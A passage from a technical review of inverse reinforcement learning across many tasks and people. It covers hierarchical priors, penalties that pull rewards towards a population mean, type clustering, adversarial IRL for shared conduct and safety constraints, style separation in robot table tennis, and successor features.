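where v is the error from one person's data alone and τ² is the variance between people. With one person this is just v, and as M grows it approaches τ². The error therefore rises with M exactly when τ² is larger than v. The flat model's decline suggests that one demonstration of a task revealed more about its reward than the average of all the other tasks did. In the household example, with four demonstrations, v was four times τ² and complete pooling was far better than none. Whether complete pooling does harm depends on this ratio, so the random environments do not show that it usually does.

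The reported loss combines all the tasks in a run, so the benefit that later tasks get from earlier ones cannot be separated from the benefit that earlier tasks get from later ones.

### A penalty in place of the sampler

Gleave and Habryka keep the idea of a population but look only for the single best set of weights. For each task they maximise

Σⱼ log P(ζⱼ | θᵢ) − (λ/2)‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²

where the ζⱼ are the demonstrations of task i and θ̄ is the average of all the tasks' current weights. (Their printed objective adds the penalty, which would drive the weights apart, but their gradient correctly subtracts it.) The cost is about that of running ordinary maximum-entropy IRL on every task.

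The penalty is the logarithm of a normal prior, up to a constant. If each weight varies between tasks with variance τ², the log-density of θᵢ is −‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²/(2τ²) plus a constant, so

λ = 1/τ²

A λ of 0.01 corresponds to a standard deviation of 10 between tasks, and a λ of 1 to a standard deviation of 1. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf infer the spread from the data, while Gleave and Habryka choose λ by hand.

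The correspondence holds only if the objective sums the log-probabilities of the demonstrations. Gleave and Habryka's gradient uses averages, which with n demonstrations is equivalent to a prior variance of 1/(nλ). As in ELIRL, the pull from the other tasks therefore doesn't fade as n grows. Using the sum would let an unusual person's own demonstrations eventually outweigh that pull.

The value towards which a penalty pulls the weights also matters. Tran and colleagues' shared-basis method penalises squared coefficients too, but pulls them towards zero, so someone with no recorded decisions gets coefficients of zero, which predict random choices. Gleave and Habryka's penalty would give the same person the average of everyone else's weights.

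### A gridworld with gold and silver

Gleave and Habryka tested the penalty in a 9-by-9 grid with walls and five kinds of cell: dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. A move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. The three reward functions gave the same rewards for dirt, grass and lava, but of the two metals, A rewarded only silver, B only gold, and A+B both. The learner did not know what each cell contained and had to learn a separate reward for each one.

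The target task had between 1 and 100 demonstrations, and the other two tasks had 1,000 each. Gleave and Habryka ran every condition five times and compared the penalty with two baselines, one that learned from the target's demonstrations alone and one that fitted a single reward to all the demonstrations.

| Method | Target A or B | Target A+B |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty towards the mean | near-optimal in all five runs after two demonstrations | the same |
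| Target's demonstrations alone | at least 50 demonstrations needed, even in the best run | the same |
| One reward for everything | never a positive total reward, even in the best run | performs well |

After 100 demonstrations, several runs of separate learning still earned a negative total reward. In its best run, the penalised method needed only one demonstration.

The direction in which the penalty pulls the weights helps explain the results. Suppose a valued metal has a reward of 1 and an unvalued metal 0. Without any demonstrations of A, its weights settle at the average of the rewards for B and A+B, which is 1 for gold and 0.5 for silver. That reward leads the agent to the wrong metal, and every method failed on A and B when it had no demonstrations of the target. But the average also contains what the tasks have in common, such as where the lava is, so one or two demonstrations only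 have to correct the preference between the two metals. For A+B, the average of the other two rewards is 0.5 for each metal, which already has the right proportions.

A single reward for all tasks fails on A for a related reason. At most 100 of the 2,100 demonstrations, under 5%, come from A, and the rest come from demonstrators who value gold. The single reward works on A+B because a policy that collects either metal does nearly as well there as the optimal policy for both. The test therefore shows that complete pooling does harm when the demonstrations are this unbalanced. Giving every task equal weight might have reduced the harm, though a single reward still could not have expressed both A and B.

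Saving about 50 demonstrations also required 2,000 demonstrations of the other tasks. This is worthwhile if the recordings already exist, but not if a household has to supply them. The separate learner had no penalty, so adding an ordinary one that pulls its estimates towards zero might have narrowed the gap a little, although it could not have provided information about where the lava was.

Gleave and Habryka tried three values of λ. With few demonstrations, results varied widely between runs at both the smallest value, 0.01, and the largest, 1. One would expect this at 0.01, where the tasks share little. At 1, Gleave and Habryka conjecture, the prior is so strong that the target's reward depends too much on which demonstrations the other tasks happened to have. The middle value, 0.1, had the best average and the least variation, and they used it for the main comparison. All three came close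 to optimal by 20 demonstrations.

A sweep like this requires the true reward to score each λ. With real people, the learner would have to choose λ by how well it predicts held-out behaviour, and someone with two demonstrations has almost nothing to hold out. The learner could choose λ using people with more data, but that would assume the person with so little data differs from the group by about as much as they do.

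### The same idea with neural networks

When a neural network represents the reward, a penalty on its parameters makes less sense, since a small change in some parameters can alter the reward a lot and a large change in others can leave it almost as it was. Gleave and Habryka tried to learn a good starting point instead. Their method starts from shared parameters φ, runs a few steps of reward learning on one task to reach parameters θ, and then moves φ part of the way:

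φ ← φ + α(θ − φ)

After training on many tasks, φ should be a reward that can be adapted to any of them with a few demonstrations. It acts as the population average, and each task's reward stays near it because adaptation takes only a few steps.

The test used a car between two hills, each with a flag on top. Reaching one flag earns 100 points and reaching the other loses 100. When the goal was always on the same side, separate learning did well from a single demonstration, so sharing had nothing to improve. When the side changed at random from run to run, separate learning was unreliable even after 100 demonstrations, and learning from the shared starting point failed too. Gleave and Habryka attribute this to the underlying method, adversarial IRL, which trains a reward network to distinguish demonstrations from a learner's own behaviour. The method seemed to fail when the best route was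 sometimes left and sometimes right. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about the value of sharing.

### When the true rewards come from the assumed prior

In the random environments, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf drew the true rewards from Dirichlet distributions and simulated softmax demonstrators, which matches what their hierarchical model assumes. Its success under those conditions is close to a mathematical certainty, because when a learner's prior matches the process that generated the rewards, its posterior mean has the lowest possible expected squared error.

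Such a test can still show whether an approximate sampler gets close enough to the right answer to realise the gain, which was far from obvious given the problem with joint weights. It can also show how many tasks the learner needs to estimate the population well. It can't show that real rewards follow a Dirichlet distribution, or that the method would work if they did not. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a statistical review, makes the general point that partial pooling does not by itself correct a wrong model.

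A simulation of this kind is particularly poor at revealing harm to minorities, because the number of unusual people it includes depends on the prior. In the glasses example, a simulation of 20 people from the normally distributed population would include someone with a weight of −1 or lower roughly once in 1,600 runs, so errors for such people would almost never affect the averages. If the 20 people came from the population with a distinct minority at −1, about 70% of runs would include at least one such person. A researcher who simulates only the first population could report excellent results for a method that fails the minority in the second.

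In the other tests here, the assumptions are at least partly wrong. The demonstrator in the initial chain test was a program that was still learning and occasionally acted at random, which is not softmax behaviour. In the gridworld, the three fixed rewards agree exactly on three kinds of cell and differ sharply on two, whereas small differences everywhere would be typical under a normal prior. The penalty worked anyway. This is mildly reassuring about the shape of the prior, but there were only three tasks, and two had 1,000 demonstrations each, which left little uncertainty about the prior's centre.

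### Types of people

A population may consist of distinct types with nothing in between. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* explains that the subgroup models for this case differ from hierarchical models mainly in their assumptions about how individuals depart from the shared part. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) infer the types, their rewards and the number of types together.

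Their prior is a Dirichlet process, which does not fix the number of types in advance. The learner goes through the demonstrations one at a time and reassigns each. The probability that a demonstration joins an existing type is proportional to the number of demonstrations already in that type, times the likelihood of the demonstration under the type's reward. The probability that it starts a new type is proportional to a constant α, times its likelihood under a newly drawn reward. If two types fit a demonstration equally well, it is ten times as likely to join a type with ten members as a type with one. Ambiguous demonstrations therefore tend to join larger types, much as shrinkage pulls the estimate for a person with little data towards the mean.

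Katupilla and Lakshminath simulated different types of demonstrators in a 10-by-10 version of Objectworld, with ten 20-step demonstrations from each type. With two types, one drawn to red objects and one to blue, the method sorted all 20 demonstrations correctly but estimated the rewards poorly. After scaling to length one, the learned weights were on average 1.355 away from the true ones, close to the 1.414 that separates two unrelated directions. A single reward fitted to all demonstrators had a lower error of 1.194, though Katupilla and Lakshminath caution that the two errors measure different things.

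With three types, agreement between the inferred and true groups fell to 0.58, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The grid happened to contain no blue objects, so demonstrators who liked blue and disliked red could only avoid red, and they often behaved like the third type. On a grid with all three colours, agreement was 0.48, because the types still visited many of the same places, and no prior can separate types that behave the same way.

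The method is also slow. Splitting the work between eight processors made it 4.8 times as fast but reduced the agreement for two types from 0.80 to 0.14 in a shortened run. Katupilla and Lakshminath attribute the drop to the way they merged the results, which counted slightly different copies of one type as separate types, and they think it can be fixed.

Methods that sort people into types pool data completely within each type and not at all between types. Gleave and Habryka object that such methods make no use of what the types have in common. In their gridworld, such a method would have to learn about the lava once from demonstrators of A and again from demonstrators of B.

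### Mice and people

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf proposed their model partly as a tool for working out what motivates the subjects of behavioural experiments. Real subjects also have reward functions that no researcher drew from a prior.

One animal can provide enough data to make pooling across animals unnecessary. Jha, Geadah and Pillow (2024), in *Modeling Complex Animal Behavior with Latent State Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied ten thirsty mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 locations, one of which had water. An earlier method had needed to combine the recordings of all the animals, but Jha and colleagues fitted a model to each mouse separately, using about 15,000 recorded moves per animal (about four hours at one move per second). They assumed that a mouse switches between a few internal states, each with its own reward for every location, and that neighbouring locations have similar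 rewards.

Three reward maps were typically enough to predict held-out behaviour. Every mouse had one that favoured the water, although the mice spent less than half of their time in that state. The remaining maps described exploration, which divided the mice into two clusters. Some alternated between two patterns of exploration, while others had one dominant pattern and occasionally used another. The maps thus revealed a common part of the reward without assuming that the mice shared one. A single set of maps for all ten mice would have captured their thirst but obscured the difference between the two ways of exploring.

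Experiments with people usually yield far less data per person, so a hierarchical prior should help most there. Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2025), in *Revisiting Cost Functions in Sensorimotor Decision-Making*, fitted a hierarchical prior to five published data sets, in which people threw bean bags, produced a force, reproduced a time interval, slid a puck or cycled a remembered distance. Each trial is a single decision, so the problem is simpler than IRL over many steps. The person perceives a target imprecisely and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, allowing for imprecision in their own movement. The cost serves as a negative reward.

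The model infers each person's cost function, the precision of their perception and movement, and what they expected before seeing the target. At the same time, it learns how each of these is distributed across the population. As in 2011, computing the best action for every candidate set of values takes the most computation. Niehues and colleagues avoid this step with the technique from *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024), which trains a neural network in advance to approximate the best action. The sampler can then evaluate the network thousands of times with little computation.

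In all five tasks, an asymmetric cost function, which treats overshooting and undershooting differently, explained people's behaviour better than the usual squared error. In four, the best cost function also included effort. Niehues and colleagues did not test whether pooling made individual estimates more accurate, and with real people there is no true cost function to compare them with. They also gave everyone in a task the same form of cost function and let only its parameters vary, so someone who ignored effort altogether could appear only as an extreme case of that form. They suggest allowing different forms for different people as an extension.

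For force production and puck sliding, the population distributions for effort and for prior expectations remained wide, although individuals differed little. Niehues and colleagues think this may mean the data cannot fully separate the two. A person who pushes too gently may dislike the effort or have expected a smaller target. Recording more people under the same conditions would leave both explanations open. They propose varying how clearly people can perceive the target, because expectations matter more when perception is poor.

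## Robot experiments: separating common from individual rewards

Robot researchers have more often modeled each reward as the sum of a common part and a specific part, as in repeated IRL, than used a hierarchical prior, which lets rewards differ in every direction. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (Glazer, Navon and colleagues, 2024) takes the goal of each task as known and infers the common part, a reward for good conduct. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (Chen, Paleja and colleagues, 2020) treats the goal as the common part and personal style as the specific part, and infers both. Most of the robots in this work are simulated, which lets researchers compare a learned reward with the true one.

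### Adversarial IRL

Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL works out how a demonstrator with a given reward would behave, and repeats this whenever the reward changes. That is impractical for a robot arm with continuous movements and unknown dynamics. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed AIRL, which alternates between training a policy and training a discriminator. The discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrator and not from the policy:

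D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s))

Here π is the current policy, and f is a neural network that serves as the reward. The learner adjusts f to minimise

−E_demonstrations[log D] − E_policy[log(1 − D)]

which is small when D is near 1 for demonstrated actions and near 0 for the policy's own. The policy then trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s).

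Suppose the demonstrator takes some action 90% of the time, and exp f is already 0.9. A policy that takes it 10% of the time gets D = 0.9 and a reward of 2.2, so it learns to take the action more often. Once the policy also reaches 90%, D is 0.5 and the reward is zero.

When training succeeds, f equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. This is the advantage of each action, or how much better or worse the action is than the overall value of the state. An advantage transfers poorly as a reward because it depends on the training environment. If the path to the goal went left around a wall during training, f still gives a high reward for turning left after someone moves the wall.

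Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward g and a potential-shaping term h:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

They proved that if the dynamics are deterministic and sufficiently connected, and the true reward depends only on the state, g recovers it up to a constant. In one test, they learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, then shrank and disabled its front legs. A new policy trained on g learned to crawl with the hind legs and scored 130. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316, and one copied from the original robot scored −59.

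### Known goals and unknown good conduct

Glazer and colleagues argue that the goal of a chore is usually easy to specify, since a camera can check whether the rubbish is in the bin. Good conduct along the way is harder, because it includes handling delicate objects carefully, saving electricity and closing cupboard doors. Their method, MT-CSIRL, gives each task its own policy πₜ and known reward Rₜ, but uses a single network f for conduct in every task:

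Dₜ = exp(f + Rₜ) / (exp(f + Rₜ) + πₜ(a|s))

The loss is the same as in AIRL. Each policy trains on Rₜ + f, with less weight on f early in training, while the policy is still bad at its task. Without this adjustment, the random initial values of f made the policies worse at their tasks.

Glazer and colleagues tested the method on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as closing a drawer or pressing a button. They invented two rules of conduct. One was to move the gripper at a speed of 0.8, and the other was to take actions of total size 3. The demonstrators were programs trained on the task reward plus one of these rules.

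These rules are deliberately simple, but the guarantee for g does not cover them. Speed depends on two successive states, and the size of an action does not depend on the state, so a function of the current state alone cannot express either rule. A network that can express them can also absorb shaping.

### Retraining a new agent on the learned reward

A policy can behave well at the end of adversarial training even if the final reward is poor, because it was trained on a changing series of rewards, each of which only had to correct the policy's latest errors. Glazer and colleagues therefore discarded the policy, froze the reward and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

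With demonstrations from a single task, the first agent learned the right speed, but the new agent did not, even on the same task with the same target. This failed retraining shows that the learned reward was missing something a new agent needed. The correlation between the learned and true conduct rewards was also only 0.18, though a low correlation is not conclusive by itself, since shaping can change a reward's values without changing the behaviour it produces.

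They next trained f on five targets within one task, for example a drawer in five different positions. New agents now reached 82% to 93% of the desired speed on new targets. The improvement did not come from a larger data set, because this experiment used 50,000 trajectories, 10,000 from each of five demonstrators, while the single-target experiment had used 60,000 from one. On different tasks, new agents reached only 20% to 50% of the desired speed, although the rule was the same in every task.

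Finally, they trained f on six tasks with five targets each and tested it on a task that had contributed no demonstrations to f.

| Agent on the unseen task | Speed | Task success | Action size | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.81 | 100% | 2.95 | 100% |
| Task reward plus learned conduct reward | 0.69 | 98.9% | 2.75 | 99.9% |
| Task reward only | 0.32 | 100% | 1.57 | 100% |
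| Multi-task AIRL without known task rewards | 0.11 | 67.5% | 1.30 | 63.5% |

The learned reward closed about three quarters of the gap in speed and 86% of the gap in action size. Its correlation with the true reward was 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for action size. Multi-task AIRL did badly even though it also received demonstrations of the test task, which suggests that knowing the task rewards matters a lot. However, the last experiment had six times as many demonstrators as the one with five targets, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

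Variety probably helps because it limits how much shaping f can contain. If f fits one task perfectly, it equals the true conduct reward plus the shaping term γVₜ(s′) − Vₜ(s), where Vₜ is the demonstrator's value function in that task. In the drawer task, Vₜ is high when the drawer is nearly shut, and f can learn this. Moving the drawer a little hardly changes Vₜ, so an f that contains this shaping can still fit all five targets. No single f can contain the value functions of six unrelated tasks, but it can contain the conduct reward, which is the same in all of them.

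This does not explain why retraining failed on the original target, since shaping is harmless there. Glazer and colleagues note that methods which update the reward and the policy together do not guarantee that the learned reward can train an agent from scratch. By the end of training, the policy mostly visits the same states as the demonstrator, so f gets little training in scoring an untrained agent's behaviour.

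The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm may add to the problem. Glazer and colleagues used soft actor-critic, which rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that AIRL with this algorithm leaves an extra term in the reward that depends on the demonstrator's policy, and therefore on the training environment. The paper recommends PPO instead for learning the reward, and soft actor-critic for training on it in other environments. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) arrives at the same combination by analysing how much training varies. But the extra term preserves the right behaviour in the original environment, so it also cannot explain the failure on the same target, and MT-CSIRL transferred well with soft actor-critic after training on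 varied tasks.

### Safety constraints shared across tasks

Some rules of conduct are closer to prohibitions than preferences. A kitchen robot should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, inferred such prohibitions from demonstrations of several tasks with known rewards. In their formulation, the policy for task k maximises

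r_k(s, a) − λ_k c(s, a)

where c is the common constraint and λ_k is a weight that rises while the policy violates it. This is the same sum as in MT-CSIRL, except that the weight on the common part can differ between tasks. The learner repeats two steps:

1. For each task, it trains a policy to earn as much of the known reward as it can without violating the current constraint.
2. It changes the constraint to penalise what these policies do and the demonstrators do not.

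If a shortcut through a flower bed would save time and nobody takes it, the learner infers that the flower bed is off limits. A learner that sees only one task tends to forbid far too much, because a single demonstrator leaves most of the environment unvisited for reasons unrelated to safety. Demonstrators doing other tasks pass through some of those places, which shows that those places are safe.

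Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze where a four-legged robot could pass through the walls but received a penalty for doing so. From demonstrations of one task, the learner inferred imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. From demonstrations of all ten, it approximately recovered the maze. Learning ten constraints separately and then averaging them, or taking the strictest at each point, failed, so in this test the tasks had to share a constraint during learning.

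Identifying the constraint everywhere would take far more tasks. Kim and colleagues give a sufficient condition that requires as many independent expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which is 324 for an 81-cell grid with four actions. Each expert must also be giving up some reward because of the constraint. The researchers argue that identifying the constraint everywhere is the wrong goal, since a robot only needs to be safe where its tasks are likely to take it. If tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the number needed for safe behaviour on average grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, though a rare task that leads somewhere new can still be dangerous.

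In simpler tests with one task, the learner was given the form of the constraint, such as a limit on speed, and found the right limit. With noisy demonstrators, it no longer found the exact constraint, but its policies were as safe as the demonstrators' and earned more reward.

A constraint learned this way can fail when the robot changes. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, proved that the method finds the states from which failure is inevitable, not only the failures themselves. A safe driver avoids hitting a tree, and so also avoids every state in which it is too late to stop. Avoiding the tree and avoiding those states produce the same driving, so the two rules cannot be told apart from demonstrations.

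For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. Its driver's demonstrations lead to the rule "never be within 10 metres of a wall at this speed". A loaded van that brakes half as hard needs 20 metres. If it follows the car's rule, it can be certain to crash while still 15 metres from the wall. A car with better brakes that follows the same rule would stay further away than it needs to.

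More tasks with the same car would not distinguish the two rules, because they are equivalent whatever the task reward. Demonstrations with different vehicles could, because the stopping distance would change but the position of the wall would not. Villin and colleagues point out that a robotics laboratory can easily vary the mass or friction of the objects a robot handles, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

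The larger rule is still useful on the original robot because it gives a warning while there is time to act. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses Kim and colleagues' multi-task method to train control barrier functions, which keep a controller away from unsafe states.

### One goal and many styles

Tennis players all want to win, but some rush to the net while others wait for their opponent's mistakes. Chen and colleagues' method, multi-style reward distillation (MSRD), describes the reward behind style i as

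Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢSᵢ

where R₀ is the common task reward, Sᵢ is a reward for the style, and αᵢ is a fixed weight. The learner knows which style each demonstration belongs to but knows neither R₀ nor Sᵢ. Each style has its own policy and its own discriminator Dᵢ, with Rᵢ in the place of f. The learner minimises

Σᵢ ( −E_demonstrations[log Dᵢ] − E_policy[log(1 − Dᵢ)] + αᵢ E_policy|Sᵢ| )

The first two terms are the AIRL loss. The third penalizes the style reward. Because αᵢSᵢ is the difference between Rᵢ and R₀, the penalty measures the average gap between a style's total reward and the common reward.

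Without this penalty, nothing would determine how the total reward is split between R₀ and the style rewards. Suppose three players' total rewards for a successful shot are 11, 10 and 9. If the learner sets R₀ to 0, the style rewards must supply the full totals, and the penalty is 30. If it sets R₀ to 10, the style rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and the penalty is 2. Both splits give the discriminators the same totals, so their outputs are the same, and only the penalty moves the shared reward into R₀.

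Shared habits also end up in the common reward, R₀. If all three players also value standing close to the table at 3, R₀ becomes 13, and the learner treats standing close as part of the task. If a fourth player with a total of 10 has no such preference, the optimal split keeps the habit in R₀ and gives that player a style reward of −3. R₀ therefore describes what most demonstrators want, which may differ from the purpose of the task.

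The penalty applies to the networks' outputs, not their parameters, which avoids the difficulty of using Gleave and Habryka's penalty with neural networks. In an earlier design, Chen and colleagues gave each style a complete reward network and added a separate common network that learned from them. This was inefficient because it pulled the styles towards a common reward that had not yet learned anything. In the final version, every demonstration trains R₀ directly.

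### Styles that programs generated

Chen and colleagues first tested MSRD on a simulated cart that balances a pendulum. They trained programs to balance it in 20 styles, such as leaning left, leaning right or swinging from side to side. They then compared the learned rewards with the true ones on a separate set of trajectories of varying quality. MSRD's task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one, compared with 0.51 for AIRL, which mixed some of the styles into its task reward. With a one-legged robot that either hopped or crawled, the correlations were 0.943 for MSRD and 0.89 for AIRL.

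The results for style rewards were less clear. Across the 20 pendulum styles, the average correlation with the true style reward was 0.78 for MSRD and 0.64 for AIRL trained on each style separately. The difference is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test (p = 0.043). Sixteen of the 20 style rewards were highest for the style they came from.

Chen and colleagues generated the styles by training each program on the task reward plus a bonus for behaving differently from the others. This suited MSRD, because every demonstrator pursued the same task reward and the true rewards had exactly the additive form that the method assumes. The experiment shows that MSRD can separate the shared and individual parts under these conditions, but not that people's rewards have this form. Chen and colleagues also did not train new agents on the learned rewards, and a reward can rank recorded trajectories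 well but still fail to train an agent from scratch.

### Adding a style only when needed

MSRD needs all the demonstrations and their style labels at the start. FLAIR, the method in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, takes unlabelled demonstrations one at a time and looks for a mixture of styles that it already knows. For each new demonstration, it

1. tries up to 2,000 random sets of weights, moves the robot by the weighted average of the known policies' actions, and keeps the mixture whose states are most like those in the demonstration;
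2. accepts this mixture if the difference is below a threshold;
3. otherwise trains a new policy with AIRL, and adds it as a new style if it matches the demonstration better than the mixture does;
4. updates the common task reward and the style rewards with MSRD's loss and an extra term that keeps the styles distinct.

The extra term links the weights to the rewards. If a demonstration is half topspin, its probability under the topspin reward should be half that of a pure topspin demonstration, so its return should be about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) lower. In the pendulum task, adding this term improved the average return from −130 to −39.

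FLAIR can thus handle a reward basis that is too small by adding a member when someone does not fit. But it detects a poor fit from the states a person visits. Someone who cares unusually strongly about broken glass will visit much the same states as any other careful person, so FLAIR would not add a style for them. The mixtures also combine actions, not rewards. If one style passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, their average may run straight into it. FLAIR should detect this because it tries each mixture before accepting it.

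In a test with 100 demonstrations, FLAIR created 17 styles for the pendulum, 10 for a simulated lunar lander and 6 for a two-legged walker. These small numbers are weak evidence about people, because the researchers built 95 of the demonstrations by randomly mixing five basic policies, so five styles would have been enough in principle. A population in which everyone has their own preferences might need many more. In a separate test with ten demonstrations, finding a mixture that matched a demonstration took 77% fewer trial episodes than training a policy with AIRL to match it equally well.

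Later demonstrations can change FLAIR's rewards for earlier ones, but its tests do not show the backward transfer that ELIRL achieved. The accuracy of the task reward and the match to individual demonstrations declined slightly as demonstrations accumulated. FLAIR also never checks whether a new style would describe an old demonstration better, although its developers suggest this as an improvement.

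### Why MSRD sometimes did worse than separate learning

The tests used ten demonstrations in each environment and compared FLAIR with MSRD and separate AIRL models. The table gives the average return on the true task reward and the score on the true style reward, and higher is better for both.

| | Separate AIRL | MSRD | FLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, task | −173 | −166 | −39 |
| Pendulum, style | −5.7 | −6.2 | −1.2 |
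| Lunar lander, task | −7,418 | −9,895 | −6,347 |
| Lunar lander, style | −12.7 | −20.3 | −4.2 |
| Walker, task | −30,637 | −74,166 | −7,064 |
| Walker, style | −5.3 | −29.8 | −4.2 |

MSRD did worse than learning without sharing in five of these six comparisons. It also matched the demonstrated states less closely in two of the three environments. Yet its common task reward was more accurate than the reward from a single AIRL model trained on all the demonstrations, with correlations of 0.59 versus 0.50 for the lander and 0.40 versus 0.28 for the walker. Sharing seems to have helped the learner find the common goal, even though its policies for individual styles were worse.

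The most likely cause is that both baselines could use only as many trial episodes as FLAIR, which needs fewer because it reuses policies. A separate AIRL model only has to match one demonstration, while MSRD has to train the common reward, all the style rewards and all the policies together. Each update for one style also changes R₀, and therefore the reward that every other policy is trained to maximise. MSRD might have caught up with more episodes.

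The averages may also exaggerate the difference. The simulations did not end when the robot fell or crashed, so failed policies kept accumulating large penalties, and a few of them could account for most of a figure like −74,166. Unfamiliarity with MSRD is unlikely to explain the difference, since Chen was a lead author of both papers.

The styles could still conflict. If running and limping need very different rewards, the penalty could pull both towards a compromise that suits neither. Testing this would require training MSRD until it stops improving, then repeating the training with a weaker penalty. Without that test, the results show only that joint training can be a bad use of a limited budget, not that the shared reward harmed the individual ones.

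### Strokes that people demonstrated

People supplied the demonstrations in two table tennis studies. In one, by Chen and colleagues, ten students moved a robot arm by hand to return balls from a machine. They learned three strokes (push, slice and topspin) from a video and performed them forehand and backhand. The researchers kept only recordings in which the ball landed on the other side and the movement closely resembled the assigned stroke.

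After 30 minutes of training per stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls, and with topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90%. To check the task reward, Chen and colleagues scored nine successful demonstrations and then edited the recordings so that the return failed. The average score fell from 1.48 to 1.28. The task reward therefore captured something about returning the ball, but a fuller comparison was not possible because the human demonstrators' true reward functions are unknown. The study had no results for AIRL on the real robot.

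The experiment provides little evidence about personal preferences, because the participants did not choose their strokes. The labels identified the stroke, not the person, so MSRD combined ten people's topspins into one style. If one participant disliked bending low and another preferred a slow swing, the method would have averaged out these differences, and the researchers' selection may already have removed them.

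FLAIR's study came closer to real preferences. One person first demonstrated four strokes, which gave the robot four basic policies. Another 28 participants each demonstrated the stroke they preferred. The researchers prepared 20 mixtures of the four policies and picked the closest for each participant. They compared it with the least similar mixture and with a policy trained from scratch on that participant's demonstrations. Participants later watched the robot and rated it without knowing the order.

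| | Task score (16 to 80) | Style score (24 to 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Closest mixture | 66.9 | 96.6 |
| Least similar mixture | 59.5 | 70.3 |
| Trained from scratch | 56.6 | 90.0 |

The large gap in style scores between the two mixtures shows that participants could recognise their own style, and that FLAIR's similarity measure matched their judgments. The smaller gap between the closest mixture and the policy trained from scratch is less certain (p = 0.032, one-sided). Several participants called the policies trained from scratch "jerky" or "noisy", so some of the closest mixture's advantage probably came from smoother movement. The policies trained from scratch also had only 20 practice episodes each.

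The robot study did not test shared rewards, because its basic policies came from direct imitation of one person's movements and its mixtures combined those policies' actions. AIRL had failed to produce any useful policy on the real robot within 20 episodes. The ratings are good evidence that a few known behaviours can serve many people, and they give some reason to hope that the same is true of rewards. But the evidence that a method can separate a common reward from a personal one comes almost entirely from programs whose rewards the researchers built as a sum.

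Recent work on personal robots has largely moved from inferring rewards to training policies that follow a stated preference. *TacStyle* (2026) distinguishes what a robot should do, such as pushing a door, from how it should do it, such as slowly or forcefully. It trains a policy on demonstrations labeled by style, and users then request a style in words. This avoids the ambiguity of separating goal from style, but only for preferences people can put into words.

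*LIBERO-PeRM* (2026) provides a simulated benchmark of 312 tasks that scores task completion separately from whether the robot respected the user's preference. Current models that turn images and instructions into robot actions struggled to follow preferences they had not trained on, but could learn them from demonstrations. The benchmark also tests whether a preference learned in one task carries over to others, and what happens when two preferences conflict. Its preferences never change the goal of the task, so it cannot show how a learner would handle people who disagree about the goal.

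## Robot and driving studies: reusing learned reward features

A shared reward for good conduct only helps people who agree on what good conduct is. If users weigh the same considerations differently, a robot can reuse its reward features φ and learn only new weights θ, one per feature, for each user. Learning the features may take thousands of examples, but the robot does this once, and later users benefit if the features cover what they care about.

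### Three features and two users

Suppose a robot carries coffee across a room. Its reward features measure how much the cup tilts, how close the robot comes to a laptop and how close it comes to a person. Users want to avoid all three, so the weights are negative. User A worries about the laptop and has weights (−1, −2, −1). User B dislikes having the arm nearby and has weights (−1, −1, −2). The table gives the discounted feature totals for three routes and each user's return for each route.

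| Route | Tilt | Laptop | Person | Return for A | Return for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the laptop | 1 | 4 | 0 | −9 | −5 |
| Past the person | 1 | 0 | 3 | −4 | −7 |
| Detour | 3 | 1 | 1 | −6 | −6 |

The robot should go past the person for A and past the laptop for B. It can also learn a lot about a new user from one comparison. If the new user prefers the route past the laptop to the one past the person, then 4 units near the laptop must be less bad than 3 units near the person, because the tilt is the same on both routes. Unless the answer was a mistake, this user puts at least a third more weight on the person than on the laptop.

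### Successor features

The totals in the table are examples of successor features, the expected discounted feature totals under a policy. If the robot takes action a in state s and then follows policy π, they are

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

where φₜ lists the features t steps later. The expected return for a user with weights θ is then

Q^π(s, a) = θ·ψ^π(s, a)

The policy and the environment determine ψ, and the user's weights enter only in the last multiplication. A robot that knows ψ for a route can therefore evaluate the route for any user immediately. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) states that this requires the user's reward to be a weighted sum of the features.

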